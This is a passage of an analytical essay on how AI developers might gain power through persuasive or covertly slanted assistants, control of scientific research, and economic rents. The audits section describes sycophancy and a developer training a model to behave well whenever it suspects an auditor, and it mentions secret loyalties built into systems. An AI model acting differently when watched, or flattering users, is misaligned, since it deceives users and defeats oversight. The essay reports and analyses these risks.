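The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A developer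 with an agenda might therefore be able to persuade people by having its assistant present many true claims for one side, without needing it to lie.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour through a real decision, though one with very little money at stake. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

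### Assistants with a hidden slant

The AI in those experiments argued openly for a position. A developer might prefer an assistant that appears simply to be helping.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant used a chatbot secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, they asked it about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and asked the chatbot to comment on their plan.

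The slant changed both opinions and budgets, even among people from the opposite party. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and added 5.5% to veterans' services. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut 6.6% from public safety and gave education 5% more. In the opinion task, the liberal slant had no extra effect on topics that liberals tend to support, because the neutral chatbot had already moved people that way.

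Participants who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. This finding is weaker than the main one, because the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed. The model was GPT-3.5, which is very old by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence that a slant can influence people than of how large the effect would be now.

A slant can also backfire, as *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found for defence spending, a subject on which people already had views. A chatbot that covertly framed the issue in terms of particular values shifted some users towards its position but pushed users with opposing values further away. An assistant that knew its user's values could avoid this by choosing a different frame. Personal information had a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.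 Observing people might matter more for a hidden slant, but nobody has shown that it does.

### How many people get news from AI

OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, but far fewer people use AI for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call them their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) reports that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

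People who use chatbots for news are younger than average (17% of the youngest age group do so, compared with 5% of the oldest) and more interested in news, so most of them probably have other sources. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That is nearly half of the users, if they describe their habits accurately.

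Judging by these figures, no developer controls what the public knows about current events. However, a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. This points towards dependence, because these people use the assistant to check sources as well as to find them.

### The Grok incident

In May 2025, Grok's political answers changed overnight. Grok is an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies to users of the social network X. Like most assistants, it has a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give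 a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's internal rules.

Users who had asked Grok about other things then received answers about South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a reply about claims of "white genocide". The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process, and xAI didn't say who it was. The Decoder (2025) adds that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

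The incident shows that a change to one file can alter what an assistant tells a large audience within hours, and that a company's internal review may not prevent it. There is no evidence that the change altered anyone's opinion. It was also very easy to catch, because Grok raised the subject publicly and out of context. If an assistant left out one argument whenever people asked in private about AI regulation, people could take much longer to notice.

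After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which was unusual. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their frontier systems. Published prompts are useful only if the company keeps them up to date. When Grok produced antisemitic replies that July, the software developer Simon Willison found that a line xAI blamed for them was missing from the history of its published prompts. Even a complete prompt would not reveal a slant that the developer had trained into the model.

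### What a small slant could do to an election

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 million people vote in an election between two candidates, and 40 million of them consult the same assistant. If a slant in its answers switches 2% of those 40 million from one candidate to the other, one candidate loses 800,000 votes and the other gains them. The margin changes by 1.6 million votes, or 1.6 percentage points.

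In general, the change in the margin is twice the share of voters who use the assistant multiplied by the share of those users who switch. A change of 1.6 points would decide a close election but not most others. The 2% is the least well supported number in the example, because none of the experiments above measured votes, and someone's agreement with a policy can shift by several points without changing their vote.

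Competition between assistants could cancel much of the effect. Suppose 30 million of the voters use a second assistant with an equally strong slant the other way. It switches 600,000 votes back, and the margin moves by only 0.4 points. This protection depends on the developers wanting different things. If they all prefer low taxes on data centres, for example, five competing assistants could share that slant without any agreement between the companies.

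The effects also fade. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained after one month. When they contacted people from the later experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. If only 14% of the effect in the example lasted until election day, 112,000 votes would move and the margin would change by 0.2 points. But someone planning to influence an election would wait until the last few days, and a popular assistant may talk to the same person every week. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or increase it.

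People may also discount what a source tells them if they think it is biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, next to a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other party. The warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and 22% of those who read it completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who didn't. Participants who read the warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT.

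A reduction of 28% would still leave 576,000 switched votes in the example. The warning also worked against an assistant defending the expert consensus. Someone who wanted to keep the public confused could therefore use the same method to discredit an honest assistant.

Getting people's attention may be a bigger obstacle than distrust. Participants in these experiments were paid, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes debating policy with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Reaching people is a serious problem for a political campaign or a foreign government, but a much smaller one for a company whose assistant people already use.

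The same researchers describe how that company could gain power even if everyone had equal access to its models. If both sides in a dispute rely on its AI to make their case, the company can decide which positions the AI will argue for. But they also think cheap, skilful advocacy could help small charities and local activists compete with much richer opponents.

### Defaults, speed and biased advisers

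Zershaaneh Qureshi, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, objected that people don't trust AI very much and wouldn't expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. The survey partly supports her. Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but 44% of those who use chatbots for news do.

Distrust protects people best when they can choose whether to use AI. The Reuters Institute found that trust predicts the use of chatbots for news much better than it predicts the use of social media. The Institute suggests that this is because people open a chatbot on purpose but come across news on social media while doing something else. An assistant built into a phone, a search engine or office software would reach people the way social media does. Google, Bing and Naver already put AI summaries in their search results, though Google leaves them out for some breaking news. The survey's 10% figure covers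 only standalone chatbots, so it misses people who read AI-written news without looking for it.

Hadshar's main point is that if AI greatly speeds up both events and the production of text, people probably won't be able to keep up unless AI decides what deserves their attention. She also thinks the general public may matter less than smaller groups that keep power in check, such as journalists and judges. She is less worried about a very bad AI assistant than a slightly biased one, because people would stop using the very bad one.

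80,000 Hours warns that AI advisers could favour the companies that built them. A company might train them to do so, or might fail to consider how its training would skew their advice. Officials can reject such advice, but they can't do so sensibly without someone else who can judge it.

A capability gap could matter far more for advice that others can't check than for persuasion. Suppose a finance ministry asks the leading developer's system how to tax AI companies, and the system produces an economic model that no economist or rival AI can properly check. The ministry can then follow the advice on trust or ignore it without knowing whether it was right. Today's capability gaps seem too small to put anyone in that position, but it could become normal after a fast intelligence explosion. A secret loyalty built into the system would make the problem worse.

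Hadshar shares some of the hope that AI will improve public understanding, since it could make fact-checking much cheaper, but she doubts everyone would benefit equally. A rich company could put millions of copies of its best model to work on a question while the public used older or weaker models. She also suspects companies will have stronger commercial reasons to automate AI research than to build tools that help people find out what is true.

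### Audits and second opinions

Outside researchers can test assistants for slant, but the usual method is unreliable. Most academic audits give a model a political questionnaire and score its answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that these answers depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the model.

One reason is *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Models acquire it in training because the people who rate their answers tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models with and without hints about who was asking. When the hint was that the user was right-leaning, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. A hint that the user was a progressive Democrat made little difference, which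 suggests that the models already treat someone who sends them a political questionnaire as left-leaning.

A single score for a model's politics therefore means little, and a dishonest developer might be able to train a model to behave well whenever the user looks like an auditor. Auditors would do better to use accounts that resemble those of ordinary people with many different views, hold long conversations on practical questions, and concentrate on subjects in which the developer has a stake. For example, they could ask whether a regulator should break up the developer, ask the same question about a rival in a similar position, and compare the arguments in the two answers. They would have to repeat the test often, because a developer can change a system prompt in minutes.

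Such an audit could find a slant that affects many users in the same way. It would probably miss one aimed at a few hundred officials, unless some of them let the auditors see their conversations. It also couldn't reveal much about what a developer learns from its users or keeps to itself. Auditors would need access to the company's records and internal models to find that out.

Using several assistants is simpler and needs no one's permission. A newsroom or a court could ask systems from two or three developers its important questions and have a person look into any disagreement. One could be an open-weight model running on the organisation's own computers, because its developer can't change it without the organisation noticing. Such models are a few months behind the best closed ones, but that shouldn't matter much for spotting a missing argument.

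The assistants may not be independent, which would weaken this approach. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train them to imitate a competitor's, so several assistants can make the same mistake or share the same slant. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their conclusions separately. If one developer got far ahead, the other assistants might also not understand its assistant's reasoning well enough to disagree with it.

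## Control over scientific research

A developer whose AI can reason in ways no other system can follow could also make discoveries that nobody else can. *Control over scientific research* means the ability to decide how fast a field advances, which questions it answers, when other people learn the results, or who gets the credit. A developer can control any one of these without controlling the others.

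The company with the best system can control research most directly by choosing which problems the system works on. Computing power is limited, so if only the company can use the system, the company decides whether it spends the next month on battery chemistry or on malaria. Research in the chosen field speeds up, while research in the other continues at the pace older tools allow.

If the developer sells access to its AGI, customers choose some of the research it is used for, but the developer still sets the terms. A high price keeps out poorer universities, and a rule against dangerous biology also stops some vaccine research. The developer could also give one laboratory access six months before competing laboratories, which might decide who makes a discovery.

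A developer controls disclosure by publishing late, in part or not at all. If it discovers something that others would have found two years later and waits a year to publish, only its own researchers can build on the discovery during that year, and anyone else working on the problem is repeating work the developer has already done.

Universities use scientific credit to decide whom to hire, and funders use it to decide what to pay for. A company that regularly got credit for other people's ideas would draw money and students away from the people who came up with those ideas.

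### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model that outsiders could not use. The manuscripts were grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

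OpenAI decided when to publish and what to leave out. It released summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems but did not disclose the prompts or the computing power used on each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim about single agents as unverified until they can use the model themselves. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). There are thousands of these, and a list would help mathematicians find the model's weaknesses.

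It is less clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed those problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

OpenAI approached some mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members accept no payment for the work and have no say in any company's decisions. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. OpenAI took some of the group's advice on how to publish, but it has continued this testing, and the group has no power to stop it.

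### What has held up so far

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after publishing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

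Formal verification means translating a proof into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he worries that some proofs in the others may contain serious errors.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI proof-reviewing tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. The tool's developers chose which results to present, but the experts' confirmation makes this fairly good evidence that OpenAI's papers often have correct conclusions but careless arguments.

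People still need to read the papers even when Lean has checked the proofs. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to check that this statement matches the one in the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

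The same problem affects OpenAI's best-known result. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's proof concludes that it can in the forced case, where an outside force acts on the fluid. The unforced case remained open, according to *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026).

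*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with its Lean version and finds that they differ. To bound one quantity, the Lean version uses five extra derivatives of a function where the written proof uses four, so it proves a weaker statement at that step. Elsewhere the two reach different bounds by different arguments. The Lean code therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The paper does not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

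OpenAI has controlled disclosure most tightly with a third result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. It announced the proof on 26 October but kept the 1,147-page text private while five outside physicists assessed the work. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. They did not publish the text, which they said they did not claim to fully understand. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that nobody has given a reason for withholding it. Outsiders can therefore check that the result is true but can't learn much from how the model proved it.

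### Does the leader have the field to itself?

Epoch AI made a cleaner comparison between developers in its FrontierMath Erdős run, giving several models the same budget on 68 open problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

Someone without access to Astra had no tested model that could solve those two problems at that price. This advantage is real but small. A model with a 2-in-68 chance of solving each problem would still fail on all 68 about one time in eight, so the run does not prove that Astra was better than any particular rival. But the failure of every other model makes luck a less likely explanation.

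Other developers have also had major successes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians have used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step is valid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Nobody outside their team had checked that result when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described it.

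No developer currently controls the pace of mathematics, although OpenAI controls what happens to its own results. Meta says its Muse Spark model, which isn't secret, helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

### Disputes over credit

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

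Claude may have added a step that the group had missed, or it may have rearranged what the group had told it. The group can publish its own conversations, but only Anthropic can find out what else the model had learned from. Anthropic therefore holds some of the evidence about who deserves the credit, and it has an interest in claiming that credit.

The Navier–Stokes announcement led to a more bitter dispute. OpenAI said it began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, and finished its proof and the Lean version by 6 September. Infobae reports that the two men accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denied. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI acknowledges they solved the Euler problem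 first. Over 8,000 people signed a statement criticising OpenAI for publishing too quickly to cite earlier work properly.

Even by OpenAI's account, the company needed only a rumour to decide where to send roughly 10,000 AI agents. If a researcher mentions a promising idea at a conference, a company with enough computing power could now beat them to the result within a week. Researchers who fear this will share less, and science will become more secretive even if no company steals anything.

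### Steps that cannot be hurried

Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI-written code can speed up a software project, applies to research in general. Let p be the share of a project's time spent on work that AI can speed up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes that work. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work in a research project 100 times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole project runs about 4.8 times as fast (1/(0.2 + 0.008)). Even if AI made that 80% instantaneous, the project would run only 5 times as fast.

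| Share of the work AI speeds up | Gain if AI is 10 times faster | Gain if AI is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The table also shows how much a lead in AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader's AI works 100 times faster than people and its rival's works 10 times faster. If AI can speed up 99% of the work, the leader finishes projects more than five times as fast as the rival. At 80% the leader is about a third faster, and at 20% about 2% faster. A large capability gap could therefore give a developer control over the pace of some fields but almost none over others.

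Drug development is close to the case in the first row. Doctors may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a drug extends their lives, and better analysis doesn't shorten that wait. Suppose a drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for trials and approval. Designing it 100 times faster would save just under two of those ten years.

Mathematics is much closer to the last row, because finding a proof requires no laboratory and Lean has made much of the checking faster. People still need a long time to understand a proof. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and another model took 17 hours to formalise it, but mathematicians were still trying to follow it two months later.

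The way the proofs are written makes this harder. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them. In Lean's main library, which people have built over years, the figure was 13%.

A developer's model can build on a proof as soon as the proof checker Lean accepts it, even if no one understands it yet. The time people need to understand new proofs therefore slows universities more than it slows the developer.

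### Could decades of progress fit into a few years?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI does as much of this work as people do, total research effort would grow at something like AI's rate, and technology would advance much faster.

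For a century of progress to take ten years, research has to go ten times as fast on average. The formula then limits steps that can't be hurried to a tenth of the time research takes now. Mathematics and software might meet this condition, but drug development as practised today does not.

The condition is less strict than it looks, because AI could change which steps a project needs. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. If better predictions raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long. Companies could also run more trials at once, and simulations might replace some experiments.

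These changes raise the number of discoveries per decade more than they shorten the wait for any one of them. In the example above, the first drug from a vastly better AI would still take eight years to reach patients. A compressed century therefore seems plausible for work that is mostly thinking, but much less plausible for medicine in the first few years. A developer would also need hospitals, patients, laboratory equipment and regulators' approval for much of this research, which would give outsiders some bargaining power over the developer.

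If progress did speed up tenfold, withholding results would become much more effective, because a three-month delay would put everyone else behind by as much research as now takes two and a half years.

### Choosing questions and judging answers

Tenfold progress across science would probably require AI that can tell which questions matter and recognise a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

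The test is weak evidence about what AI can do now. It covered only two cases, the judges may have been harder to please because they already had their own answers to the same questions, and developers have since released stronger models. But it helps explain why mathematics has moved so much faster than open-ended research. A famous conjecture comes with a precise question and a clear standard of success, both of which are often missing when the question is about how AI systems behave.

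As long as AI is weak at this kind of judgement, the direction of research depends on the people who have it and on their employers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups that specialise in AI for mathematics.

### How far academics depend on companies

The best data on dependence come from AI research. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures are old and cover only one field. Researchers in other fields, such as chemistry and history, rarely need to train large models, but many could come to depend on using them.

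Some of this dependence begins with free access. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of the company's best ChatGPT models. This will help many people who could not otherwise afford them, but it doesn't include the unreleased model behind the October results. A laboratory that has built its methods around a free tool is also in a weak position if the terms change.

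In June 2026, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. They warned that hiring and funding could come to favour people who use AI over those who lack access to it or object to the companies that control it. They also feared that questions suited to AI would get priority over others, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. This could change the direction of mathematics even if no company intends it, because a young researcher who needs results quickly will choose problems on which the available tools work.

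### Public computing and access rights

CDR.cz's *Technologické firmy míří s AI do matematiky* reports that the Leiden group advised governments to invest in public computing infrastructure. Some governments already do. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips for researchers. The American government's pilot of a National AI Research Resource, launched in 2024, gives researchers computing time and other tools, but AI companies donate some of these resources.

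Public computers of this size can run large models and train small ones, but can't compete with the companies at training the best ones. In 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre had about 200,000 chips, more than 35 times as many as Isambard-AI. A public programme also can't run a model whose developer keeps the parameters private, so it would have to use open-weight models, which are a few months behind the best released models.

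At the current pace of AI progress, a public system running on models a few months old would still be very useful. If a typical result in the October release took only three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a modest public budget could pay for similar work on thousands of problems that no company cares about. The Navier–Stokes effort reportedly cost millions of dollars, which a government could afford occasionally but a mathematics department could not. If AI began doubling in capability every month, however, such a system would do little to keep universities level with the leader.

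Public money can't buy access to unreleased models, but governments could require a developer that uses one for scientific research to reserve some of the model's capacity for vetted academics. Panels of scientists commonly decide who gets time on a telescope, and a similar panel could allocate this capacity. That would take some decisions about the direction of research away from the company. Researchers could also use their access to check claims such as OpenAI's statement that single agents solved most of the problems.

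This right would have some of the same weaknesses as the compulsory sale that Cotra proposes. It would also do little to prevent late publication, because a developer could share its model and keep its own discoveries secret.

A register of attempted problems would help more with late publication and disputes over credit. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance so that they can't leave failed trials unreported. AI developers could record each major problem before running a model on it, along with any outside work that prompted the attempt, and an independent body could keep the record sealed for a fixed period. This would have established when OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes, and it would eventually reveal the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. It would not prove what a model had learned from its users, and a company could cheat unless inspectors could compare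 the register with its computing logs.

Mathematicians disagree about whether to work with AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI, calling the October release a demonstration of power rather than of scholarship. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard later that month and recommended lasting partnerships guided by the mathematics community, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

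A boycott by mathematicians would deprive OpenAI of recruits, expert checkers and some of its prestige. It would do less to slow the company's research, since the model can already produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them. OpenAI still needs mathematicians to find the model's mistakes and explain why its results matter, so they probably have more bargaining power now than they would if AI learned to do both.

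## Control over economic production

*Control over economic production* means the ability to decide who can produce what, on what terms, and who gets the income. A developer could have this control without owning any factories if it supplied something that every factory needed. Workers can bargain with employers because employers need them, just as mathematicians can bargain with OpenAI because the company still needs them. AI that did workers' jobs would take away their bargaining power.

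Warnings about AI and wealth often combine three claims:

1. Income moves from workers to the owners of capital.
2. Among owners of capital, income moves to AI developers.
3. Among AI developers, income moves to one company.

Each of these can happen without the next. Suppose workers now get $60 of every $100 of income and AI cuts this to $20. If anyone can run good AI cheaply, most of the other $80 may go to the owners of land, mines, power stations and factories, and only $5 to AI developers. Even if developers get $40, ten companies might share it. A company could also monopolise AI while workers still earned most of the income, if AI remained a small part of the economy.

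### When workers' share falls

How much income workers keep depends on how easily AI can take their place. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use σ% more of it relative to human work. Let M be the amount of work machines do, including AI, and L the amount people do, and set both to 1 today. A standard production function makes output

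Y = [0.4 M^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If employers pay for each kind of work what the last unit of it adds to output, workers' share of income is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 (M/L)^((σ−1)/σ))

This share starts at 60%. As machine work grows relative to human work, the share falls if σ is above 1 and rises if σ is below 1. The table gives the result if machine work grows a hundredfold and human work stays the same. (At σ = 1 output takes the limiting form M^0.4 × L^0.6.)

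| σ | Workers' share | Output compared with today | Wages compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 13% | 21 times | 4.6 times |

Wages rise in every row, even where workers' share collapses, because machines still can't fully replace human labor. So a fall in workers' share doesn't by itself mean workers get poorer.

Wages can fall if AI does exactly the same work as people and other things production needs, such as land, energy and buildings, are scarce. Suppose output is R^(1/3) × (L + A)^(2/3), where L is the work people do, A is the work AI does and R is everything else production needs. If A grows from zero to nine times L and R stays fixed, workers' share of output drops from 67% to under 7%, and wages fall by more than half. If R also grows tenfold, wages recover fully, but workers' share stays under 7%.

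Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives a reason to expect AI to substitute closely for human labor. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical work, and displaced workers could move to jobs that required more thinking. If AI does the thinking too, there may be no better jobs to move to. The usual reply is that every earlier wave of automation created new tasks for people, and that people may prefer a human teacher or nurse even when a machine is just as good.

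A RAND simulation suggests that the economy could grow 3.8 percentage points faster with AI agents that act on their own than with specialised AI tools for workers. But agents are also more likely to replace workers than to help them. A fall in workers' share of income is not clear evidence of AI's effects. Carvalho notes that this share had already fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression in America before companies adopted AI widely.

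### Who gets paid for AI's work

In the second example, AI's work earns 60% of all income. This money could go to the company that trained the model, but also to whoever owns the chips, the data centre or the power station.

At present, suppliers get most of the revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion of that, or 55%, on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). After its other costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million. The widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor measure of how the business is doing, since most of it is an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation.

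Some of the spending on computing is an investment in training future models, and the 55% could fall as the company grows. But the figures illustrate how a company can sell a very valuable service and keep little of the value.

### What a leader can charge

*Rent* is income from controlling something others need, minus the cost of supplying it. The rent a leading developer can collect depends on what its customers could use instead.

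Suppose the leader's model makes a task worth $100 to a customer. An open-weight model makes the same task worth $90 and costs $1 to run, which leaves the customer with $89. The customer will pay the leader only if the deal leaves at least $89, so the most the leader can charge is $11. In general, the ceiling is

(value with the leader's model − value with the next-best model) + price of the next-best model

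If serving the customer costs the leader $3, it earns a rent of up to $8 on each task, which has to pay for its research. If the open model improves until its work on the task is worth $99 to the customer, the ceiling on the leader's price falls to $2 and the leader loses money on every sale. If no other model can do the task and the customer has no other way to do it, the ceiling is $100.

A developer can have the best model in the world without being indispensable to anyone. Open-weight models are currently only months behind, so the leader has to keep improving just to maintain its economic rent.

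The example assumes that a slightly worse model is almost as useful, which isn't true of every task. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that in computer security a defender may need a model at least as good as the attacker's. A bank gains very little from a second-best model that misses the flaw a thief finds. Smith expects the same in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and competitive advertising. For such work, the next-best model might be worth $20 to the customer instead of $90, which would raise the ceiling to $81.

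### Customers who can't go back

Carvalho's essay describes how a few AI companies could absorb much of the world economy, a result he calls an "AI black hole". He presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In his scenario, governments want to beat China and badly need economic growth, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them and protect their secrets. The companies can then borrow more cheaply than others and buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and the firms that use their models.

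The companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. A firm might dismiss its accountants and rebuild its procedures around one developer's model, and the developer could then raise its price. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. In the example above, if switching to the open model would cost the customer $20 per task in retraining and disruption, the most the leader can charge rises from $11 to $31. A large enough supplier could also threaten to cut off a firm or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

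He adds that this works best if the leading developers act together, since otherwise a customer can switch to another one. A customer can also protect itself by signing a long-term contract before it lays off any staff, or by using two suppliers from the start, as many companies already do with cloud computing. However, a small firm may not be able to afford these precautions.

Government support is less certain than the story suggests. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon this year over military use of its models (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A government that wants to control AI companies may also be reluctant to let them buy the power grid.

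Carvalho also considers the opposite case, in which AGI is cheap to build and run. Small organisations could then have their own, and threats to cut off access would no longer work. Profits might go instead to companies that build products on the models. In the 1990s investors expected Cisco, which supplied internet equipment, to become enormously profitable, but Google, Facebook and Amazon gained more from the internet. Carvalho thinks the companies building on AI models could still become very powerful, because a firm staffed by AI agents can expand without hiring.

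### Will AI make central control more efficient?

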